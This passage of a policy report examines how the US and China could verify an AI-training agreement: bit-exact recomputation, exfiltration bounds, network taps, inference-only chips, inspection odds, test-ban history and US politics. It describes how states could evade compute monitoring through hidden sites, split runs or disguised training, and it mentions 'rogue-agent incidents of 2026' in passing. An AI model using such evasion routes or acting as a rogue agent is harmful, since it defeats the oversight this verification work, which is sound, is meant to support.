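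The inspected state still takes a risk, because machines that its rival trusts will handle its models and its customers' data. Cankaya warns that at this stage a leak of even a few bits could matter. A deliberate fault can reveal one bit, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. The room may need only about three racks of equipment, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

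The design also needs people to watch who enters the building and what they touch, guard the cabling and inspect parts at random. Cankaya suggests guards of diverse backgrounds who can check on one another. This could mean a permanent foreign presence, like that of the American inspectors who lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk.

### Getting the same answer twice

Repeating a computation proves little if an honest repeat can give a different answer. Computers round their results as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only two significant digits. If it adds 0.04 to 1.0, the result rounds back to 1.0, and adding another 0.04 still leaves 1.0. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.08, and the total rounds to 1.1. AI chips divide their sums among many circuits, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software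 and the number of requests the chips process together.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce these rounding decisions. Cankaya reports doing this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model with about four billion adjustable numbers. The operator has to record details such as the software version and the number of requests in each batch, but the checking machine does not need the same chips as the operator's. Nobody had yet made the simulation efficient, but that matters less if inspectors repeat only a tiny sample of the work.

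*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a less exact test. Inspectors would measure how well a permitted computation predicts each piece of output. The better the prediction, the less capacity the output has to smuggle out results of undeclared work. Under the paper's proposal, either the inspecting or the inspected state could repeat the computation, in an enclosure that the other controls.

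Both designs could eventually use a zero-knowledge proof, the method that inspired the warhead comparisons. The operator would prove mathematically that a model produced a given output, without the rival's machines ever handling the secret data. This still takes a lot of computing. Cankaya reports that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with 13 billion adjustable numbers. An earlier system, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with 81 million. Neither system reproduces the exact rounding of an AI chip.

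### Unsolved problems

Cankaya and the paper's reviewers disagree about how detailed the evidence needs to be. Cankaya wants to identify every pass of data through a model, because totals would not reveal whether a site was running an unapproved model or using an approved one for a forbidden purpose. A reviewer replying to the online version, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, argues that an early system only has to produce enough signal to raise a warning, and would rely mainly on rough evidence about whether a site is training or serving models. Such evidence might be enough at first for Daley's rule on declaring large training runs, since the rule does not restrict how anyone uses a model.

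Cankaya lists many engineering questions, and several could decide whether the design works:

- **Ordinary traffic.** Much of the data that crosses a data centre's links has nothing to do with AI models. Nobody has established how much of it inspectors could explain.
- **Training.** The chips in a large training run exchange enormous amounts of data. Inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap its fastest internal links, and engineers are still testing whether optical splitters can cope with those speeds.
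- **Isolation.** The groups of chips must have no other useful way to communicate. Existing shielding is designed for secret facilities and is hard to produce in bulk.
- **False alarms.** A mismatch does not reveal its own cause, and the two states need a procedure that reliably separates faults from cheating.

Finding undeclared sites would still depend on the chip count and on intelligence.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets targets for checks on sites whose operators say they only run finished models. Its author would be confident that the checks would substantially slow training only if at least one of three targets were met: inspectors account for more than 95% of the computation, operators wipe the machines' memory every few minutes, or repeating computation leaves less than 0.01% of the outgoing capacity open to hidden use. The author knew of no prototype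 that met any of them. The second seems especially far off, because Cankaya expects that wiping the working memory of one group of chips would take tens of minutes and wiping its drives would take hours.

### What exists beyond paper

Some of the parts are ordinary commercial products. Stock exchanges, telephone companies and security agencies use network taps, and Cankaya cites Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to monitor its exchange traffic in Frankfurt. Those taps record data for an owner who trusts them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) describes a version that would compute hashes and that two hostile governments would both accept, but it is still only a design.

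Tests on complete AI servers had begun by the summer of 2026. The engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot that combines taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo was also working on memory wipes and power analysis. Lucid Computing, a start-up, had fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team that tries to defeat the checks has authority over Lucid's test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. These are the right kind of trials, but the announcement gave no detection rates or error rates for either trial.

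Software can also help interpret the evidence. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to judge whether a machine was training or serving a model, and how large that model was. This is promising for early warning, but an operator trying to mislead the software would be a much harder test.

The pieces do not yet form a system that a government could rely on for its security. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which produced a risk assessment for the US government, expects that a disaster may one day lead Trump to ask Xi for a halt. But he told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped does not exist today.

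### How the main plans combine these methods

| | Aim | Main tools | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Baker and colleagues** | Check rules on models, data and code at large sites | Six layers: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Human sources fairly soon, hardware after much more research |
| **Oxford Martin initiative** | Check rules on AI development in data centres | Simple monitoring devices and a data centre that both sides have verified | Within a few years, with serious effort |
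| **MIRI** | Halt dangerous AI work | Chip counts, monitored data centres and limits on training and use | Chip counts almost immediately |
| **AI Futures Project's Plan A** | A US–China deal that other AI and chip-making states later join | Declared data centres with added monitoring hardware | Initial hardware would cost several billion dollars |

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to get past all six. They limit the plan to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which spares smaller users. But some layers could fail together. Whistleblowing and interviews can both fail if the people involved are loyal or frightened, and a host that expels the inspectors can disable the taps and sensors at the same time. Baker and colleagues concede that a cheat could probably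 get around the chip and monitoring hardware until research advances, and that nobody knows how well the human sources would work.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford Martin plan, proposes analysing the evidence in a data centre that both states have verified. One shared building would be easier to guard than an evaluation room at every site, but secret records would have to travel to it, perhaps in encrypted form. Cankaya prefers to keep them where they are. The paper also predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons, which is discouraging for hopes of verifying the understanding on human control that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit.

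MIRI wants governments to be able to stop AI development altogether. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes controls on training models, running them and modifying them after training. If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late and governments have to control its use. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that states could find and monitor every relevant facility with little effect on consumer hardware.

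Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the others could check that it was doing so, without a world regulator. The American objection to global governance applies less to this arrangement than to a powerful international agency. Plan A estimates that the first hardware would cost several billion dollars, but nobody has yet built this equipment at scale. Cankaya's target is for the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

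### Chips that cannot practically train a model

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired" pause on training. New inference-only chips would run finished models efficiently but restrict operations that training needs, so that inspectors would eventually have fewer machines to watch. Training, unlike inference, requires the computer to work backwards from a model's errors to find out how each adjustable number contributed.

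One version would build an approved model permanently into a chip's circuits. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them because the built-in model soon becomes outdated. Members of the group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that a pause would make these chips more attractive, since the models would stay current for longer.

The plan has three parts:

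1. The United States and China, ideally with other countries, stop the production of chips that can train frontier models.
2. They register and monitor the existing chips.
3. As factories produce more inference-only chips, operators retire the old ones.

The researchers think this could hold for ten years or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Controlling production is plausible because it depends on so few companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. China has made progress with older types of machine, but Fithian says it still needs foreign parts.

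In its first years, the plan would depend on the same unfinished monitoring tools as the others. If the two states started with 10 million chips that can train models and retired a fifth of the remaining ones each year, they would still have about 3.3 million after five years and about 1.1 million after ten. Fithian accepts that the tools need more time but argues that they do not have to be perfect, because an evader would need a vast number of chips for months to move beyond today's best models.

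The inspecting state must also confirm that a rival's chip sold for inference cannot be used for training, which again raises the problem of distrusted hardware. This should be easier than ruling out every hidden function. A single altered chip might be enough to leak a secret, but training a frontier model would take many thousands of altered chips, so inspectors could look for them by testing random samples from the factory. However, an owner may not want to hand over a chip for testing if it has a secret model built into its circuits.

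The market is already moving towards specialised chips. In August 2026, OpenAI presented Jalapeño, a chip for inference. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, said in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript* that the reason was efficiency. Jalapeño suggests that companies will pay for hardware that specialises in running models, but it is not evidence that such hardware would withstand a determined attempt to train on it.

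A pause of this kind goes much further than Daley's rule. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. That would make it harder for China to cheat, but Beijing might also see the pause as a way to preserve an American lead, much as the 1964 freeze would have kept Moscow behind in missiles. The researchers consider only the case where both governments already want a pause. One of the researchers, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

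### What two rivals could do now

If a crisis came before the advanced tools were ready, the two states could still declare their chips, admit inspectors to count them, install power meters and cameras, and protect people who report violations. These measures would provide useful evidence about capacity and location, but only rough evidence about what the chips were doing.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a simple stopgap, a pause during which American companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside users. A government could order this quickly and check it by inspecting the companies' records. A rival without access to those records would have to distinguish training from serving, the task today's tools perform least reliably.

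Verifying that chips are switched off is much easier. The operator cuts the power, inspectors seal the supply and the racks, and cameras and meters confirm that nothing restarts. Nobody has to examine a model or trust a chip. The 100,000-chip site in the earlier example draws 150 megawatts when busy. If inspectors could not explain one megawatt of the load remaining after the shutdown, that would be enough to power about 670 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would need about 12 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

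A full shutdown would also stop the services that businesses and the public rely on, so governments would probably accept one only in an emergency, or for clusters used only for training. They could switch off part of a site instead. With 80% of the chips off, a training run that would have taken 30 days on the whole site would take at least 150. The inspecting state would not know what the remaining 20% were doing, but it would have more time to find out. Hidden data centres would remain a risk in either case, and if both states had switched off most of their declared chips, even a fairly small hidden cluster could give a state that cheated an advantage.

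## How much checking is enough, and who decides?

No combination of these methods would catch every violation, so two governments that want an agreement have to decide how much undetected cheating they can risk. They can use probability theory to calculate how many inspections would give a particular chance of detection, but not to decide what chance is enough. Disagreement about that is one reason the 1963 nuclear test ban did not cover underground explosions.

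### The odds of finding a violation

Suppose a state declares N sites, r of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors pick n sites at random to visit. The chance that they visit at least one offending site is

1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible selections that miss every violation.

Take 200 sites, with four in violation. If inspectors visit 88, the chance that they miss all four is 112/200 × 111/199 × 110/198 × 109/197, or about 10%, which leaves a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one site is in violation, the chance is simply n/N, and reaching 90% takes 180 visits. Random visits therefore work much better against widespread cheating than against a single violation, and one large site is enough for a forbidden training run. (These figures assume that inspectors recognise a violation when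 they reach the right site.)

Inspectors could improve their odds by sampling chips instead of sites, because a large run leaves traces on every chip it uses. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips keep hashes of the model they are training. A single record from a forbidden run would let inspectors prove the violation. If the run used 1% of a state's chips, a random sample of about 230 would have a 90% chance of including at least one chip from the run, whether the state had 100,000 chips or a million. Shavit thinks an organisation about the size of the IAEA could monitor runs of 10^25 operations or more. But the method depends on chips keeping accurate records, which rivals cannot take for granted.

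Sampling also gives inspectors no information about sites missing from the list. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that a state might tamper with the population that inspectors sample. If the state in the example hides a 201st site, inspectors can visit all 200 declared sites and still miss it.

Nobody knows how many AI chips a state could hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. The large data centres Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

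In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts can run about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, these would take about 300 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide 100,000 chips, enough to finish the run in 30 days, though they think this would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

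Baker and colleagues estimate that a monitoring system's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a cheat will usually choose the route with the poorest monitoring. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, the overall chance is about 30%, and more visits to declared sites would hardly raise it.

### When cheating pays

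How high the chance of detection has to be depends on what the cheat could win and lose. Let G be the gain from a violation that nobody detects, L the loss if someone does, and p the chance of detection. Both G and L are relative to keeping the agreement. Cheating does not pay if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × G, which means

p > G / (G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives this rule for arms control. It is simpler than Coe and Vaynman's condition, which also accounts for the possibility that secret work fails and defines G and L slightly differently. The table applies Avenhaus's rule to one violating site among 200.

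| Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of detection must exceed | Visits needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of the loss | 20% | 41 |
| Equal to the loss | 50% | 101 |
| 10 times the loss | 91% | 182 |
| 100 times the loss | 99% | 199 |

A small inspection quota fails to deter a state that expects a very large gain from a violation. Inspecting seven of 200 sites a year gives a 3.5% chance of finding a single violation, which deters a state only if it would lose about 28 times as much from detection as it would gain from success. A government that expects a secret model to give it a lasting lead may not believe its rival could impose such a penalty. It may even expect the model to protect it from punishment, in which case its expected loss from detection shrinks as its expected gain grows.

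### Late warnings and false ones

Avenhaus also models inspections that vary in timing, assuming that a thorough inspection at the end of each period finds any violation and that lighter inspections during the period may find it sooner. The cheat gains more the longer the violation goes undetected. If the penalty is larger than the most the cheat could gain in a whole period, the final inspection is enough to deter cheating.

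That reasoning fails for an AI model, because the violator keeps benefiting after inspectors find the violation. It still has the model and may have copied it. As Daley puts it, a system that detects a training run only after the violator has the model "provides information, not a warning".

Suppose a forbidden run at a declared site takes 30 days, and inspectors make surprise visits at random, on average once every 90 days. They have a 28% chance of arriving during the run. To raise this to 90%, they would have to visit about every 13 days, or about 5,600 times a year for 200 sites. Even then, an inspector who arrived on day 29 would have only a day to stop the run. Human visits are therefore a poor main defence against a fast violation. Daley calls for records that chips produce during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps.

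More checks also produce more false alarms. If inspectors make 500 checks a year and 1% of checks on honest activity wrongly indicate a violation, they will get about five false alarms a year. If one of the 500 checks covers a real violation and has a 90% chance of detecting it, only about 15% of the alarms will be genuine.

Requiring a second, independent test with the same error rates to confirm the first would reduce false accusations to about one every 20 years, but it would lower the chance of catching the real violation from 90% to 81%. If both tests relied on the same faulty software, they might fail together, and the second would add little.

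False accusations weaken deterrence as well as trust, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest state has a chance a of a false accusation that costs it F, Avenhaus's condition becomes

p > (G + a × F) / (G + L)

With G and L both at 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 50% when there are no false alarms. If a is 20% and F is 5, it has to exceed 55%.

A cheat can also exploit false alarms by blaming real evidence of cheating on a malfunction. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on checking AI computing, recommends testing the equipment in advance to learn which faults it typically produces. The parties would also agree on a series of steps that disclose more and more information until they can tell whether an anomaly came from error or malice.

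### Three inspections or seven

In July 1958, scientists from the Soviet Union, the United States and its allies met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban, reports that the scientists had seismic records from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada. They recommended about 170 monitoring posts around the world, which they expected to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest. Soviet experts estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and American experts estimated 100.

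Within months the American estimates became much more pessimistic. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that, based on data from new tests in Nevada, 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists had learned that the real number was close to zero.

Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. In theory, this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An American government panel thought a factor of ten more likely, which would make a 20-kiloton test look like one of 2 kilotons. Soviet scientists accepted the theory but saw no proof that it would work in practice. Soviet negotiators asked why a country that wanted a treaty was paying people to find ways around it. American experiments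 with chemical explosives in 1960 broadly confirmed the effect, though they weakened the signal by a factor of less than 300.

Washington cut the number of inspections it wanted in the Soviet Union from 20 a year in 1960 to between eight and ten in late 1962, then to seven. The Soviet Union had offered three in 1960. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. A year later, it offered two or three.

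American research had by then lowered the estimate of unexplained events in the Soviet Union to 10 to 15 a year. This counted only events above magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. Smaller tests would have been hidden among more earthquakes. The table uses the sampling formula to show how much the number of unexplained events mattered, assuming that inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test.

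| Unexplained events a year | Secret tests among them | Chance of finding one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1 | 25% | 58% |
| 12 | 3 | 62% | 95% |
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 3 | 9% | 20% |

Better seismology could do more for detection than four extra inspections. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that recent advances already made the American demand look unwarranted. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* records that American diplomats had told their Soviet counterparts in January that two or three inspections were unacceptable because every party needed confidence in the number. Kennedy's officials disagreed among themselves about how many would be enough.

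In a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested a way around the deadlock. He could not tell whether the Soviets no longer wanted a ban, were bargaining hard, or had a leader whose domestic politics kept him from accepting more than three inspections. But almost three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets, so the United States could accept three inspections for the whole country and add three for these areas alone.

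Wiesner thought this would deter secret tests about as well as six inspections that could take place anywhere. The arithmetic supports him, because if 12 unexplained events followed the same pattern, only about three would fall outside the two areas, and the national quota could cover them all. He also proposed five-year quotas, which would allow up to eight inspections in a suspicious year. He sent a longer version to the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, on 19 June, but the negotiators in Moscow gave up on a comprehensive ban within days of the talks opening in July.

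Agreement on the number of inspections might not have saved the comprehensive ban. At hearings in March, Romney said that setting off an explosion in a cavity could weaken its seismic signals 200-fold, and Richards and Zavales conclude that a comprehensive ban lacked the support to win a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Kennedy instead submitted a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could rely on its own national technical means. The Senate approved it 80 to 19. In return for their support, the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that extensive underground testing continue. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

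The experts were too pessimistic. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the 170 posts. Part of the improvement came from comparing two kinds of seismic wave, because earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do. Seismologists were only beginning to publish this method when the treaty was signed.

### What counts as adequate

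Political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that better data alone would not have ended such disputes. Her *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* describes how American verification standards changed with the people in power. In the first decade after the Second World War, the US government insisted on proof that intrusive inspections worked before any limits took effect. In the 1960s, the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin and their colleagues proposed a looser test for limited agreements, under which verification was "adequate" if it could deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time to prevent harm. The Reagan administration replaced this test with a stricter demand for "effective" verification and more on-site inspection, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*.

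Each standard rests on beliefs about the rival. For example, seven inspections would have a 58% chance of finding one test among 12 events. A supporter who thinks Moscow wants the ban, and would suffer badly if exposed, can call this a strong deterrent. An opponent who expects Moscow to cheat can point to the 42% chance that the inspections would miss the test. Supporters also tend to compare an imperfect treaty with an unlimited arms race, while opponents compare it with a treaty that everyone keeps.

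People who oppose a treaty for other reasons can present any remaining doubt about verification as a fatal flaw. *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990), a dissertation on the test-ban talks, finds that states agree on verification when the main players want the limit and think workable checks would not cost too much. It finds that talks fail partly because each side designs its checks as an adversary, which adds to the fear of cheating and spying, and partly because opponents of a limit make the real design problems worse. A later article on test-ban talks, *The politics of verification* (1993), argues that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring to protect continued testing.

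### When the sceptics are right

A warning about evasion may be sincere and correct. In an exchange on arms control, Wellen and Ford set out a conservative argument for strict checks, which is that a state needs limits mainly on rivals it cannot trust, and that if it expects to obey the rules itself, it has to be very sure the other side does too. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed how badly a treaty without inspections could fail.

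Sceptics of the test ban had evidence as well. In December 1961 the United States set off a 3-kiloton explosion about 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Seismologists first estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, which would have identified it as an earthquake. The Soviet Union had resumed testing that September after a pause of nearly three years, with a series that it had evidently prepared in advance. A panel headed by Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, estimated that explosions below 1.5 to 3 kilotons could escape detection in one common type of rock. Nitze said such tests would allow the Soviet Union to study most of the important principles of nuclear weapons development.

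The cavity method was real too, but showing that evasion is possible does not show that a state could do it cheaply or secretly. American engineers planned to spend $3.2 million on a cavity for a test of just 0.1 kilotons. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun building it.

A sincere sceptic and a saboteur can make the same claim, so asking what result would change the claimant's mind is more useful than guessing at motives. Claimants who answer that no result would are objecting to the agreement itself, and better monitoring will not satisfy them.

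### Settling the standard in advance

Daley proposes that the parties agree beforehand on which methods of evasion to test. For the example agreement, these would include a hidden data centre, a training run split among several small sites, and one disguised as customer service. Independent teams would repeat the tests, disclose who paid for them and report a range of likely detection rates. A panel with access to secrets could keep its methods confidential but publish its conclusions. Joint scientific tests could start before there is a treaty.

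The test-ban record suggests that such tests would narrow a dispute but not end it. The 1960 experiments made the 300-fold claim harder to defend, yet Congress was still hearing about a 200-fold effect three years later. Daley accepts that the results will not reassure a government that distrusts the panel. Gallagher recommends that the parties make more verification decisions together and design checks to reassure honest states as well as catch cheats.

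The two governments could also settle the standard before they have a suspected violation to argue about. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, it might look like this hypothetical version:

| Question | Agreed answer |
| --- | --- |
| How large an undeclared run must monitoring detect? | 2 × 10^26 operations |
| With what probability? | 90% at declared sites, 70% elsewhere |
| How soon? | Before the run is half finished |
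| How does a split run count? | As one run, if its parts contribute to the same model |
| What justifies an accusation? | Two independent tests and a chance to explain |
| When do the parties revise the threshold? | Every year |

Shavit gives a reason to tolerate the gap between the threshold and the first answer. Model performance improves slowly as computation increases, so missing a run of less than twice the permitted size may not matter much. With 10,000 hidden chips, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would take about 19 months, giving insiders and intelligence agencies more than nine months to expose it before the halfway point. With 100,000 chips, they would have about 29 days before that point. The 70% target might be realistic for the smaller site and too ambitious for the larger one, although a larger site is easier to find.

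Avenhaus gives a theoretical argument for announcing the rules in advance. If inspectors can decide each time whether to check, full compliance cannot last. Checking a state that always complied would produce only false alarms, so the inspectors would stop, and the state would then have reason to cheat. In Avenhaus's model, inspectors avoid this problem by committing to always check and announcing the rate of false alarms they will accept. But the commitment has to be credible, and a new government can abandon its predecessor's standard, as Reagan's did.

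Agreeing on a standard is also hard within one country. The Heritage Foundation (2019) complained that Americans had never agreed on what separated a good nuclear deal with Iran from a bad one, and it faulted the 2015 deal for leaving Iran with 5,060 centrifuges. Supporters of that deal would probably have written a different standard. If the standard is written down, critics at least have to say whether they dispute the evidence or want a lower risk than their government accepted.

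Experts should not decide for the government how much checking is enough. Before the Geneva meeting in 1958, an American panel of scientists and officials judged that the political advantages of a test ban were large and the risks small. The panel had no diplomats or political scientists, and its critics used this against it. A technical secretariat for an AI agreement would be less open to such criticism if it reported only what the monitoring could detect, how quickly and with how many errors, and left the two governments to defend accepting the remaining risk at home.

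## Who inside the United States and China would have to consent?

Trump and Xi could sign the example agreement, but each would need others in his own country to carry it out. An American president would need Congress to give inspectors a lasting right to inspect private data centres, and companies could challenge that right in court. Xi can probably overrule any single opponent, but he would depend on ministries, provinces and companies to report honestly. In both countries, the people who keep the records would be best placed to defeat the agreement without being noticed.

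### How a president could commit the United States

| Form | Approval needed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | 34 senators can block it |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house, though Senate rules usually mean 60 votes | Congress can attach conditions |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | It rests on the president's existing powers, and a successor can end it |
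| Matching pledges | The president alone | Neither state is legally bound |

A 1961 law bars the president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Congress passed such an act in 1972 to approve the SALT I limit on long-range missiles. Lawyers could argue over whether the law covers Daley's rule, because the rule requires declarations but doesn't set any caps.

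In October 2023 President Biden, acting alone, ordered developers to tell the government about AI training runs above 10^26 operations. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew every few years. The order was close to the American half of the example agreement. Trump revoked it about 15 months later, in January 2025 (Mondaq, *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework*). China would have little reason to open its data centres in return for a promise that could end as quickly.

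### What Trump rejects and what he might accept

Trump has repeatedly rejected international regulation of AI. On 14 September 2026 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Eight days later he told the United Nations that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He repeated the objection in Shenzhen in November, but added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

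He has also told a television interviewer that he does not mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, provided the rules do not leave the United States second to China, which he said had no such limits, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Iranian agency Mehr. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as saying after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

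These statements are easier to reconcile than they look. Trump objects to a world regulator and to rules that would restrain only Americans, and the example agreement contains neither. It does have a joint secretariat, which opponents could call small-scale global governance. The larger obstacle may be his belief that "whoever wins SI wins". If he means this literally, he has the same reason to refuse as any state that expects a decisive lead.

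### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of oversight:

- controls inside the company that monitor models during training and use
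- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The Accord does not provide for a common auditor or testing method, so companies' audits may be hard to compare. However, its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

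Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates. The White House statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), contains these commitments:

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the outside auditor |
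| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance (the companies "will aim" to do this) |

None of this obliges a company to declare a training run or admit a government inspector. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the September meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies own data centres where other firms train their models. Daley's rule would have to bind them, because a data centre's owner controls its power meters, its cabling and who can enter.

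The Accord could still help an agreement with China. Auditors hired now will learn how to test company records, and Congress could later turn some of the promises into duties. Several of the companies say they want more. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in September that they would need the government's help with international coordination. His statement is a useful sign of support, but he gave up nothing by writing it. Asking OpenAI for its chip inventory would be a better test of that support.

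### Congress, the states and the public

No federal law yet requires developers to declare training runs. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

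The main bills in Congress concern different parts of the problem:

- The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, both attached to the annual defence bill, deal with chips that might reach China.
- Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in military AI. Neither had passed by late November.
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in September 2025 that developers of advanced models must submit them to government evaluation.

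Only the Hawley–Blumenthal approach would create the kind of domestic oversight that the example agreement needs. The chip bills may pass first, and they would make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept the agreement.

Some states have gone further than Congress. California requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report serious safety incidents to the state. But in December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. If the courts strike down such laws before Congress replaces them, the US government will have less information to share through the incident channel with China.

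A treaty will still need votes from both parties after the November 2026 elections, because no party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, any bill the old one has not passed lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it and find sponsors again.

American voters seem to favour domestic rules on AI. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The survey came before the rogue-agent incidents of 2026, which may have increased support for rules. But a person can want safety rules for OpenAI and still object to a Chinese inspector in Texas, so the survey is weak evidence of support for the example agreement.

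### The law on entering a private data centre

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan.

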